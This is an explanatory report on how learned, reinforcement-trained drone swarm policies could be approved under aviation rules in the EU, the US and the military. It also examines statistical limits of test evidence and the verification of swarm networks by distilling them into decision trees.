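In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples with known correct answers, and in unsupervised learning the model looks for patterns in data without such answers. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the NPA's framework will later extend to reinforcement learning. A learned swarm is therefore outside the proposal because of how its policy was trained, and possibly also because of its autonomy.

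It is too early to say what the consultation changed, because EASA had not published its responses to the comments as of September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. It was absent from a May copy of EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, and AVweb described it in September as still to come. This proposal matters more for drones, because EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists rules on unmanned aircraft and their operation among the regulations EASA intends to adapt. Issue 3 was not final either. EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still called it "proposed" in early December.

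SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE are writing the industry standard together, SAE as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. Their 2025 presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *ARP6983 / ED-324*, set a publication target of June 2026. SAE's first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now gives the date as 31 December 2026, and the standard was still a draft at the start of that month.

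The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It applies to a "machine learning constituent", a bounded set of one or more models with their data processing, which developers treat as a single unit for assurance. Developers may not use the draft if their hazard assessment calls for an assurance level above C. This limit might exclude a swarm flying over a crowd, even if its policy had been trained on labelled examples.

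The draft also leaves out human factors, so it will not cover what a swarm's operator should see. EUROCAE plans a separate report on human factors, due on the same day. Its report on reinforcement learning, described as "considerations and gap analysis", is due on 30 June 2027. A gap analysis lists what is missing and would not itself give applicants an agreed way to comply. SAE and EUROCAE intend to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of the standard, but their presentation gave no date for it.

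### Why reinforcement learning does not fit the existing guidance

A policy trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily keep learning in flight. The policies on Zhou and colleagues' drones were frozen before take-off, so a rule against learning in service would not exclude them. They fall outside the draft standard because of how they were trained.

Testers can check a network that recognises runways by comparing its outputs with the correct labels people have given the images. No such label exists for a search drone's next turn. The reward scores what happened but does not identify which action would have been right, and several quite different turns may be equally good. An engineer who wants to apply learning assurance must therefore decide what counts as an error.

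The guidance on data is also hard to apply to reinforcement learning. With labelled images, an inspector can check whether the collection contains enough fog, snow and night landings. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own actions determine which situations it trains on. If it learns early to avoid narrow valleys, it may get little further practice in them, even though the simulator contains plenty. The inspector would need to examine which situations the policy visited, as well as the simulator and the reward.

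Common generalisation bounds assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. In flight, observations are not independent, because each depends on earlier actions, and one poor turn can lead a drone into situations that were rare in training. When several drones learn together, each drone's environment includes its teammates, so retraining them changes that environment. Evidence from testing a policy with five copies of itself may not hold if two of those copies are updated.

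The mefby essay says that EASA's draft Issue 3 covers training scenarios alongside data, which suggests how the agency may approach the problem. For Level 3, the essay also describes remote oversight, in which a person steps in when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent technical system replaces the human monitor. Both seem better suited to a swarm than continuous supervision of each drone, but they depend on detecting problems that may develop between drones while each one appears normal.

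Cooperation between vehicles has received less attention than reinforcement learning. EASA's and EUROCAE's scope statements neither include nor exclude it. EASA uses "human-AI teaming" to mean a person working with a machine, not machines working with each other. The use cases in Issue 2 include visual landing guidance, automatic taxiing and corrosion inspection, but none involves coordination between vehicles. A developer could treat the policy on each drone as one constituent, but deadlocks and spreading faults arise between constituents. Even a finished standard for reinforcement learning might not specify who must provide evidence about these failures.

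### Approving the operation instead of the aircraft

Most small drones never go through the full certification process. The binding EU Regulation 2019/947 divides drone flights by risk into open, specific and certified categories. Operators in the specific category usually need an authorisation, for which Article 11 requires a risk assessment. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA recognises SORA as an acceptable means of compliance, so an operator may use another method if the authority agrees.

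Suppose a forestry company wants to survey a hillside with six drones. Each is less than a metre across and flies at no more than 25 metres per second, and fewer than 50 people live on each square kilometre below. Under SORA version 2.5, the ground risk class is 3. If the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft is low, the two risks combine to give level II on a scale from I to VI. The level determines which safety objectives the operator must meet and how strong the evidence must be. A declaration is often enough at the low end of the scale, but an independent body checks the evidence at the high end. In the EU, drones for operations at levels V and VI need a type certificate.

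A learned swarm could therefore get approval for a low-risk operation without anyone explaining its policy. SORA focuses more on whether the drones will stay inside the permitted area. For the stricter form of containment, developers must follow a recognised standard for any software whose errors could directly take a drone outside that area and its safety margin. No such standard exists yet for a learned swarm policy, so the company has a strong reason to use a separate, conventionally written program to enforce the boundary.

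SORA comes closest to explainability in its objective that the operator's displays and controls should be clear and should not contribute to mistakes. This objective addresses problems like the one at the Melbourne light show, where the pilot did not know about a wind-speed reading.

SORA's ground risk table uses the size and speed of one aircraft. That works reasonably well if failures are independent, but most of the drones in Melbourne fell in the same event. The forestry company and its authority would have to consider separately whether gusts, interference or a shared flaw in the policy could bring down all six drones.

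Rules against one pilot flying several aircraft may affect a swarm sooner than rules about machine learning. In the United States, Part 107 of the aviation regulations forbids a person to act as pilot for "more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time", though the FAA can waive this rule, as it does for light shows. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for flights beyond the pilot's sight that would let one person oversee several highly automated aircraft. In Europe, several of EASA's ready-made risk assessments limit each pilot to one aircraft at a time, so a swarm operator generally needs its own assessment.

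The fire service that wants to buy six search drones might be exempt from much of this. The EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, excludes aircraft carrying out search and rescue or firefighting for a public authority, unless the member state chooses to apply it. Where the exclusion holds, national rules determine what evidence the service needs, so the requirements for the same swarm may differ between countries.

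### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general rules, an approach Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as it stood in 2025. When existing methods clearly do not fit a new system, the FAA and the applicant agree on a special way to show compliance and record it in an "issue paper". The agreement applies only to that project, so another developer cannot simply rely on it.

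The leading example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins documented the network's design, the conditions for its use, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper on that basis. The function had development assurance level D, and a pilot could ignore its advice. The case shows that the FAA will accept new kinds of evidence for a trained network. But a swarm acts on its network's outputs immediately, and the consequences depend on what other drones do.

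The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance* is strategic guidance, not a regulation. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and favours the former for first approvals. A swarm policy that stays fixed in service therefore fits the FAA's preference, though it falls outside EASA's initial limit to supervised learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA sees uncrewed aircraft as suitable for gaining early experience, and that certification will require AI decisions to be traceable to requirements and open to human understanding or oversight. Because either understanding or oversight would be enough, a swarm developer may be able to meet that second requirement through effective oversight long before anyone can explain the network.

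### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

The EU AI Act is binding, but most of its duties do not apply directly to aircraft. It counts an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws and needs an independent conformity assessment. According to EASA slides, those laws include aviation legislation. But the Act lists aviation among the sectors with their own approval systems, so Article 108 requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards doing so.

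Those requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 13 also requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". For a swarm, "output" could mean each drone's acceleration or the group's search pattern. An operator who can interpret the accelerations may still not understand the pattern, so aviation rules will need to specify which meaning applies.

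In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to an amendment that postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Swarm developers' duties will come from the aviation rules, which have no adoption date yet, so the 2028 date is not their deadline for complying with the Act.

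### What replaces civil rules for military swarms

The Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, does not apply to military aircraft, although it requires states to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft. The EU's basic aviation law excludes military flights, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. National authorities and defence ministries set their own requirements.

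In the United Kingdom, the Military Aviation Authority regulates military flying through Regulatory Articles, which separate what people "shall" do from acceptable means of compliance and guidance. Article 1205 requires a safety case for an air system, with lighter arrangements for the smallest drones. British defence standards define a safety case as "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. "Comprehensible" describes the argument, so a developer could present a clear argument, based on tests and a hard limit on how close drones may fly, for a learned policy that nobody understands.

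The Ministry of Defence adds requirements for AI in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, whose first part is a mandatory directive within the ministry. The directive puts into practice the ministry's 2022 ethical principles, one of which requires AI systems and their outputs to be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals". The ministry also wants the means of understanding to be an explicit part of the design, which is harder to achieve with an explanation tool added after training. However, the word "appropriately" leaves the people responsible for each system to decide how deep the understanding must be.

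The January 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. It binds the defence department but does not apply to unarmed platforms such as a swarm used only for reconnaissance. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also requires rigorous verification and validation, and realistic testing against opponents who adapt.

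The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In Auterion's Maryland demonstration, the operator picked the tank and the spots to hit, so the drones were at most semi-autonomous under this definition. If a learned policy chose which vehicles to attack, the five drones would probably need senior approval. The directive does not distinguish between learned and hand-written coordination.

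NATO's members adopted six principles for responsible use of AI in 2021. Under the principle of explainability and traceability, AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures, with verification and validation by NATO or its members. The principles are political commitments rather than airworthiness rules, and they do not specify how to measure an explanation's fidelity or whether it must cover one drone or the whole swarm. NATO's use of "traceability" also covers whether people can review how a system was made and used, so a developer could meet it with good records even though the code cannot be traced to requirements as DO-178C expects.

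Non-binding technical guidance offers more practical advice. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, from a European Defence Agency working group, sets out a ten-step process. In a 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the US Department of Defense urges test teams to get involved early in development. It warns that results from particular tests are hard to generalise because some models are opaque and complex, sensitive to small changes in input and frequently updated. Approval of a military or civil swarm depends heavily on generalising from such tests.

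## How much testing can show

Testers can fly a swarm without understanding its policy, so testing is the most obvious substitute for tracing requirements to code. How much testing proves depends on how rare failures must be and how many independent trials the testers run.

### Reliability targets

A reliability target is the highest failure rate an authority will accept, usually given per flight hour. It becomes stricter as the possible harm grows. For large passenger aircraft, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* gives these guideline figures:

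| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious injury or death of a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion |

For small drones, EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which contains the European text of SORA, aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Most crashes over thinly populated land hurt nobody, so drones there are allowed to fail much more often. According to EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022), an operation at SORA's level II is allowed to lose control once in 100 flight hours, and one at level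 III once in 1,000. The forestry company's survey with six drones was at level II.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

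The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. If the true failure probability were above the limit, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The probability that the system is good enough also depends on how likely that was before the tests, so it need not be 95%.

If a swarm completes ten test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability of failure per run is still 26%. After 300 such runs, the limit falls to about 1%. To show with the same confidence that a system meets a target of one failure in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

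EASA applies this rule to drones. A designer who relies on flight tests needs at least 30 hours without loss of control for level I, 300 for level II and 3,000 for level III. EASA does not consider the method feasible from level IV upwards, although the equivalent British guidance, the UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, lists 30,000 hours for level IV. The British guidance also warns that flight hours may not allow an accurate analysis of software, and suggests other methods, such as model checking.

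A single loss of control during testing raises the statistical requirement from 300 hours to about 474. Under EASA's procedure, the designer must also find the cause, and any change to the design may invalidate hours already flown. A developer who retrains the policy after each failure could therefore have to restart the testing.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), is the classic account of these limits. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one. Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the last faults are so rare. Extrapolating from one experimental program,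 they estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take 340,000 years.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The two positions are compatible if they concern different reliability targets. Three thousand hours of flight testing is expensive but achievable, so tests can support a low-risk swarm operation, but not a claim that a swarm over a stadium has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure.

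### What counts as one trial in a swarm

Suppose the six forestry drones fly together for 50 hours without a crash. The developer could report 300 drone hours without a crash and an upper limit of 1% on the chance of a crash per drone hour. But all six drones use the same policy and fly in the same weather. If a flaw in the policy would bring them all down together, the test provides only 50 swarm hours of evidence. The limit for each drone is then about 6% per hour, six times what the developer reported. To support the 1% limit against shared failures, the swarm would have to fly for 300 hours without a crash, or 1,800 drone hours.

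The developer should therefore state the unit for counting failures before testing starts. The Melbourne light show had 427 failures if the unit is a drone and one if it is a show. An insurer replacing drones might prefer the first count, while an authority that wants to know how often swarms crash needs the second. For search flights, the best unit may be a mission, since each one includes take-off, dispersal and regrouping, which carry different risks.

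EASA did not design its test method with this in mind. Its replies to comments on the method refer to a standard that requires at least three aircraft, and they leave the maximum open to agreement. Pooling hours across aircraft makes sense for motors and batteries, which wear out separately, but copying a network onto more drones adds little evidence about the network. For drones that fly relative to each other, EASA recommends examining "common mode failures", which affect several drones at once, and adapting SORA in consultation with the authority. It leaves the risk of collisions between drones to a future revision. Its definition of such operations also assumes centralised flight management, which a swarm does not have.

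Training a different policy for each drone would help, but the developer could not assume that the policies fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. Over a million test inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Butler and Finelli also show how hard such a dependence is to detect. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably see no joint failure.

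Trials can also depend on each other in time. Three hundred missions during one calm week are close to a single trial of the weather. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate how much confidence remains when an assessor doubts that trials are independent. In some of their scenarios, a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with some failures. This is because a system that works for months and then fails for weeks can also produce a long clean record, and a few isolated failures, each followed by successes, are evidence against that pattern. They also find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but they warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations can lead to dangerously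 optimistic claims.

The number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of drones. If the hillside is divided into 100 squares and each drone is in a different one, six identical drones can be arranged in about 1.2 billion ways and twelve in about a million billion, before counting differences in speed, wind or lost messages. The 3/*n* rule still works, because it needs only a random sample of the situations the swarm will meet, however many there are. But it limits only the average failure rate across those situations. The sample can miss an arrangement that nearly always causes a crash, and that arrangement could become common if the operator starts using the swarm differently.

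### How many runs are behind a benchmark score

Zhou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 1.00 over ten random seeds in their benchmark. A seed is a number that fixes the simulator's random choices, such as where the drones start. They do not state in the main text how many episodes they ran with each seed. If they ran one, a perfect score in a given setting rests on ten runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26%. If they ran 100, it rests on 1,000 runs and the limit is 0.3%, provided that episodes with the same seed differ enough to count as independent. A run with 100 drones still counts as one trial, because the drones share a policy and react to each other.

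*Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) reports 100 test episodes of 5,000 steps each. With that many episodes, a failure that never appeared in testing might still occur in up to 3% of episodes. The 500,000 steps are not independent trials, since each step starts where the last one ended.

Neither benchmark was meant as safety evidence. Ten seeds can be plenty to show that one controller beats another whose success rate is below 10%.

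### Combining simulation, search, laboratory and flight

Simulation is the only practical way to get very large numbers of runs. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would complete three billion simulated hours in about four months. But to apply the result to real drones, the developer would have to show that the simulator leaves out nothing that causes a crash more than once in a billion hours. Chiu and colleagues' simulator, for example, contained no overhanging branches, so more runs in it would not have revealed that danger.

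Most random runs are also uneventful. A search program looks for failures, using the result of each run to choose the next. One of the tools by Yao and colleagues maps how the drones can affect each other and tries the pairs most likely to produce a collision. The map raised the tool's success rate more than tenfold. A second technique, which adjusts the attack step by step using the slope of an objective function, cut computing effort by more than two-thirds.

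Such a search is designed to pick bad situations, so the share of runs that fail overstates the failure rate. The 27% in Gross and colleagues' search, for example, was about five times the rate from random starts. Testers can correct for this with importance sampling if they know how much more often a situation occurs in the tests than in real use. If strong gusts affect one flight in 1,000 and the testers simulate them in half of all runs, they count each failure in a gust as 1/500 of a failure. The correction works only if the estimate of one in 1,000 is right and the testers have thought to include gusts.

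Testers can then check whether a simulated failure also happens in the laboratory by recreating the starting positions with small drones in a netted hall, then cutting a radio link or stopping a motor. EASA allows a designer to replace some flight hours with ground or laboratory hours if those hours give at least as much confidence. Once the developer has dealt with the failures and frozen the policy, testers can run a fresh random set of missions to provide the clean record. Runs used to improve the policy should not count towards that record, because the developer has already adapted the policy to them.

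Flight data collected after approval can add to the evidence. In an example from EASA, an operator approved at level II for areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre flies 3,000 hours without losing control. The authority could then allow level III operations over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, if all other conditions stay the same.

Records from many operators can cover more flight hours. DCRO's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), a white paper from a group of drone operators, argues that SORA's assumptions about flyaways are unrealistic. It defines a flyaway as a flight that leaves its intended area through loss of control and ends outside it. DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025) reports that the operators counted one flyaway in 1,411,183 flight hours, compared with SORA's estimate of one in 10,000. If the operators reported every case and the hours were independent, the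 upper limit on the flyaway rate would be about 3.4 per million hours. A swarm developer using the same aircraft could cite such data as evidence about the motors and radios, but not about a new policy.

### A robot swarm tested at several levels

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, checked the same requirements by several methods and compared the results, an approach they call corroborative. Their swarm had five ground robots that fetched items in a mock cloakroom 3.7 metres square. The robots followed hand-written rules, not learned policies, to move at random and avoid obstacles.

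One requirement was to keep the fire exit clear. No robot could enter a red zone in front of the exit, and only one at a time could enter an amber zone around it. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one with realistic physics, and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built a mathematical model of the swarm from the simulation data and checked it with a program called PRISM.

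The simulations and the physical trials all showed that the swarm broke the rule. In the model built from the simple simulator, PRISM found a path to a violation by the 11th time step. The work also exposed other problems, including that robots in the simple simulator spent more time avoiding things than searching or carrying. The researchers proposed a radio beacon to keep the robots away from the exit but had not yet tested it.

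The methods agreed easily here because the violation was so common. In an average trial, at least one real robot was in the red zone for more than a third of the time. If violations had been rare, the physical trials could have added little evidence of that, because even five trials without a violation would have left an upper limit of 45% on the violation rate. The model would not have solved this problem either, because the researchers averaged the data over all trials before building it, and averaging can hide a rare bad run.

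Later work has applied parts of this approach to trained policies. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) trained policies to imitate human operators and other trained policies, and included experiments with real robots in a walled 2 by 4 metre arena. The researchers repeated training five times for each mission. Repetition helps separate the quality of the training method from the luck of one run, but an authority would still need evidence about the particular policy used in flight. Formal checking is harder to carry over to trained policies. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, finds that the most formal methods are the hardest to scale up.

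### Measuring the gap between simulator and reality

The cloakroom study also measured how much its detailed simulator differed from reality. The simulated and real robots ran the same code, and overhead cameras tracked the real ones.

| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
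| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The simulator made the swarm look safer on all three measures, by factors of 1.6 to 4, so no single correction would fix all three. The simple simulator seems to have been even further off, since in the model built from its data a robot was in the red zone at only 14 of 200 time points. These figures are rough because there were five physical trials and the camera data had some gaps. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest that the differences might shrink over many more trials, which would be too expensive to run. More trials would reduce the effect of chance but would not correct a consistent error in the simulator.

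A drone developer could use such a comparison to set a safety margin. The developer would simulate a set of flights, carry them out with real drones, and compare the smallest gap between drones in each case. If real gaps were up to 0.4 metres smaller than predicted, drones required to stay two metres apart would need a gap of at least 2.4 metres in simulation. The margin applies only to conditions like those flown. Zhou and colleagues simulated up to 100 drones but flew at most 16, so their simulator's error is unknown for 100 drones, where the air is more crowded and the radio channel busier.

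### Conditions that nobody has tested

Suppose the six search drones complete 3,000 clean missions in winds of up to 8 metres per second. That record alone is no reason to expect clean missions at 9. Engineers can find such a reason for a motor by calculating the wind speed at which its thrust is no longer enough. They can also read a hand-written rule that makes a drone turn away at three metres and see that it does not depend on wind. They still have to work out whether the drone can turn fast enough, but they know what it will try to do.

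Testers don't know how a neural network will respond at a speed they haven't tested. At 9 metres per second, its response to a neighbour might stay the same, or it might change sharply because the drone tilts further and its sensor readings are unlike those in training. More flights at 9 metres per second would resolve this for that speed but not for 10. The million billion arrangements of twelve drones present a similar problem. Testers could treat most of them as equivalent if they knew that the policy responds only to the nearest neighbours' distance and speed, but test results alone cannot establish this.

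Knowing how the policy works could give engineers a reason to trust it in untested conditions, if that knowledge were accurate there too. An engineer might try to get this knowledge by fitting a short, readable set of rules to the network's decisions. But checking those rules against recorded flights can only show whether they match the network in the conditions those flights covered. Can anyone show that a readable account of a policy also holds in conditions where the swarm has never flown?

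## Checking a readable copy of the policy

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Each test compares a quantity, such as the distance to a neighbour, with a fixed number, so a computer can often work out what a tree will do in every possible situation, including ones that never came up in a test flight. Doing the same for a large neural network usually takes too much computation. Several research groups have therefore trained trees to imitate networks and then proved properties of the trees.

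A developer can fly such a tree in place of the network, so that the proof applies directly to the controller in use. Or the developer can keep flying the network and present the tree as evidence about it, but then someone must also show that what is true of the tree is true of the network.

### Trees that replace the network

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that produces decision trees meant to replace the network. The network first plays a game, and a program fits a tree to its decisions. Then the tree plays, and the program records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached. Small errors can lead the tree into situations the network would have avoided, so the tree needs examples of how to recover. The program repeats this cycle many times and keeps the best tree.

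VIPER gives more weight to situations in which a mistake would be expensive:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*V(s)* is the expected future reward if the network stays in control from situation *s*, and *Q(s,a)* is the expected reward if the player first takes action *a*. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst available action. It would be close to zero for a drone alone in open sky and large for a drone about to meet another. In the video game Pong, VIPER's perfect player had 769 nodes (tests and end points), while a similar method without the weighting needed 7,967.

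For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues then wrote the game and the tree as one logical formula and used a solver to check whether the tree could ever lose. The solver found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle might swing back and forth and miss it. Either adding one test at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer removed the fault. After each repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree would never lose, which test games alone could not have shown.

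The original network did not have this fault, so the copying introduced it. The researchers say they could not tell whether the network had other faults. The proof about the repaired tree therefore doesn't show whether the network can lose.

A swarm needs a tree for each drone, and the trees have to work together. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) grows all the trees at the same time and predicts the other agents' actions before adding each new test to a tree. In one of the paper's games, two defenders have to cover two targets, only one of which the attacker wants. When the researchers trained the trees separately, the tests in both trees mostly concerned the attacker's target. With joint training, each tree's tests mostly concerned a different target, so the defenders covered both more often. The trees had at most six levels, and the teams had two or three members.

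In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) developed HYDRAVIPER, a much faster successor. Its trees have four levels, so each contains at most 15 tests. The trees controlled traffic lights at up to seven junctions at least as well as the networks did. But when three agents had to spread out over three targets without colliding, which is closer to a drone swarm's task, the trees' penalty score was about 18% worse than the networks'. A developer who uses small trees to make the controllers easier to check may have to accept a less capable swarm.

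### From a drone's network to a checkable model

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) leave the network in control and use trees only to check it. Their main experiments simulate five to seven drones trying to capture three stationary targets on a 20-by-20 grid. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within eight cells. Each simulated mission, or episode, ends after 200 steps or when the drones have captured all the targets.

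The first stage describes each drone's situation with 50 hand-designed features. Of these, 15 are spatial, such as the distance to the nearest neighbour; 20 concern communication; and 15 concern the task, such as the time left. A tree fitted only to the 14 raw numbers in a drone's observation matched the network on 78.2% of decisions. With all 50 features, agreement rose to 97.9% in a five-drone team.

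In the second stage, Farooq and Iqbal fit one tree per drone to 100,000 of the network's decisions, then measure fidelity on 20,000 others. Each tree has up to 15 levels and about 1,800 tests.

The third stage translates the trees into a model for PRISM, the checking program that the cloakroom study also used. The model is a Markov chain, which lists the possible states and the probability of moving from each one to the next. PRISM can calculate the total probability of all the paths that lead to a collision, whereas a simulator only samples some of them. The translation uses only whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". The model's randomness comes from the drones' starting cells and from the ends of the trees' branches, where the model sometimes replaces the tree's action with a random one. How often it does this depends on how mixed the network's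 decisions were at that end point.

A joint model of five drones would have far too many states, so the last stage checks collisions between two drones at a time. The other drones become random processes, whose behaviour the researchers estimate from 1,000 separate episodes. They then add up the results for all the pairs:

$$P(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{i<j} P(\text{drones } i \text{ and } j \text{ collide})$$

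This is called the union bound. If the figures for the pairs are right, the sum cannot be too low, because an episode in which two pairs collide counts twice. Five drones form 10 pairs and seven form 21. For three drones, the researchers could also check the whole team at once. The sum was 0.12%, close to the direct result of 0.10%.

PRISM may have checked a simpler two-drone model than the one Farooq and Iqbal describe. They report about 160,000 reachable states per pair, but two drones on 400 cells already have 160,000 combinations of starting positions. The messages, captured targets and time steps that the model is supposed to track would add more states.

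### Eighteen properties and a conflict between two of them

The researchers wrote 18 requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic, a notation for statements about how likely something is to happen over time. The collision requirement is

$$P_{\le 0.01}\,[\,\Diamond\ \text{collision}\,]$$

The diamond means "at some point", so the probability that two drones are ever in the same cell during an episode must be at most 1%. Under this definition, two neighbouring drones that swap cells in one step do not count as colliding, although real drones probably would collide.

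Farooq and Iqbal report that the five-drone swarm met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five about safety. To see whether the results also held for the original networks, they ran the networks for 10,000 episodes:

| Event within an episode | Requirement | Trees, checked with PRISM | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
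| All drones keep the minimum separation | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| The drones make a coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The swarm missed two requirements, one for capturing all targets and one for dividing up roles. But it reportedly met another requirement, which was at least a 70% chance of capturing three or more targets. There are only three targets and the time limit is the same, so both capture requirements describe the same event, whose probability cannot be both 43.8% and at least 70%. Unless the definitions differ in some unstated way, the swarm met 15 or 17 requirements, not 16.

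The form of the drones' messages also affected the checking. With two other kinds of network, whose messages were lists of continuous numbers, fidelity fell to 86.3% and 84.7% and checking took more than three times as long, although the drones completed their task about as often. A developer who plans to check a swarm this way therefore has a reason to choose a fixed set of messages before training, even if nobody knows what each message means.

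### Whether the result holds for the network

The trees and the networks disagree on 2.1% of decisions. Farooq and Iqbal give a formula for how much this could matter in the worst case:

$$p_\theta \le \hat{p} + H\varepsilon$$

Here *p̂* is the probability of a bad event under the tree, *p*_θ its probability under the network, *H* the number of steps and ε the share of decisions on which the two disagree. As long as the tree and the network choose the same actions, they produce the same flight. The formula assumes that any disagreement could lead to the bad event.

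With 200 steps and ε = 0.021, the second term is 4.2, which is the average number of times a drone's tree and network would choose different actions in a full episode. Since no probability exceeds 1, the formula does not narrow the range of possible values, as the researchers acknowledge.

For the formula to guarantee a collision probability of at most 1%, the disagreement rate would have to satisfy

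$$\varepsilon \le \frac{0.01 - 0.003}{200} = 0.000035$$

The required fidelity is 99.9965%, or one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions. Even a perfect match on the 20,000 held-out decisions would not have demonstrated this fidelity, because the 3/*n* rule requires about 86,000 independent decisions without a disagreement. The formula also counts only one decision per step. If five drones each make a decision at every step, and any of them may disagree, the required fidelity rises to about 99.9993%. A larger tree with 20 levels and about 4,200 tests reached only 98.3%.

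The overall rate of agreement can also be misleading. Bastani and colleagues show this with the example of a corridor that has a large reward down a side turning partway along and a slightly smaller one at the right-hand end. The expert goes left and takes the turning. A copy that always goes left agrees with the expert everywhere except at the turning but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly as much.

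It therefore matters where the disagreements occur. In the drone study, 68% occurred in crowded areas and only 7% when another drone was within two cells. Farooq and Iqbal offer this as the reason the safety figures match so well. But drones may spend very little time that close together. If only 1% of all decisions are made within that distance, the tree and the network disagree on about 15% of them. To judge the risk of collision, a reviewer would need the disagreement rate for those close encounters.

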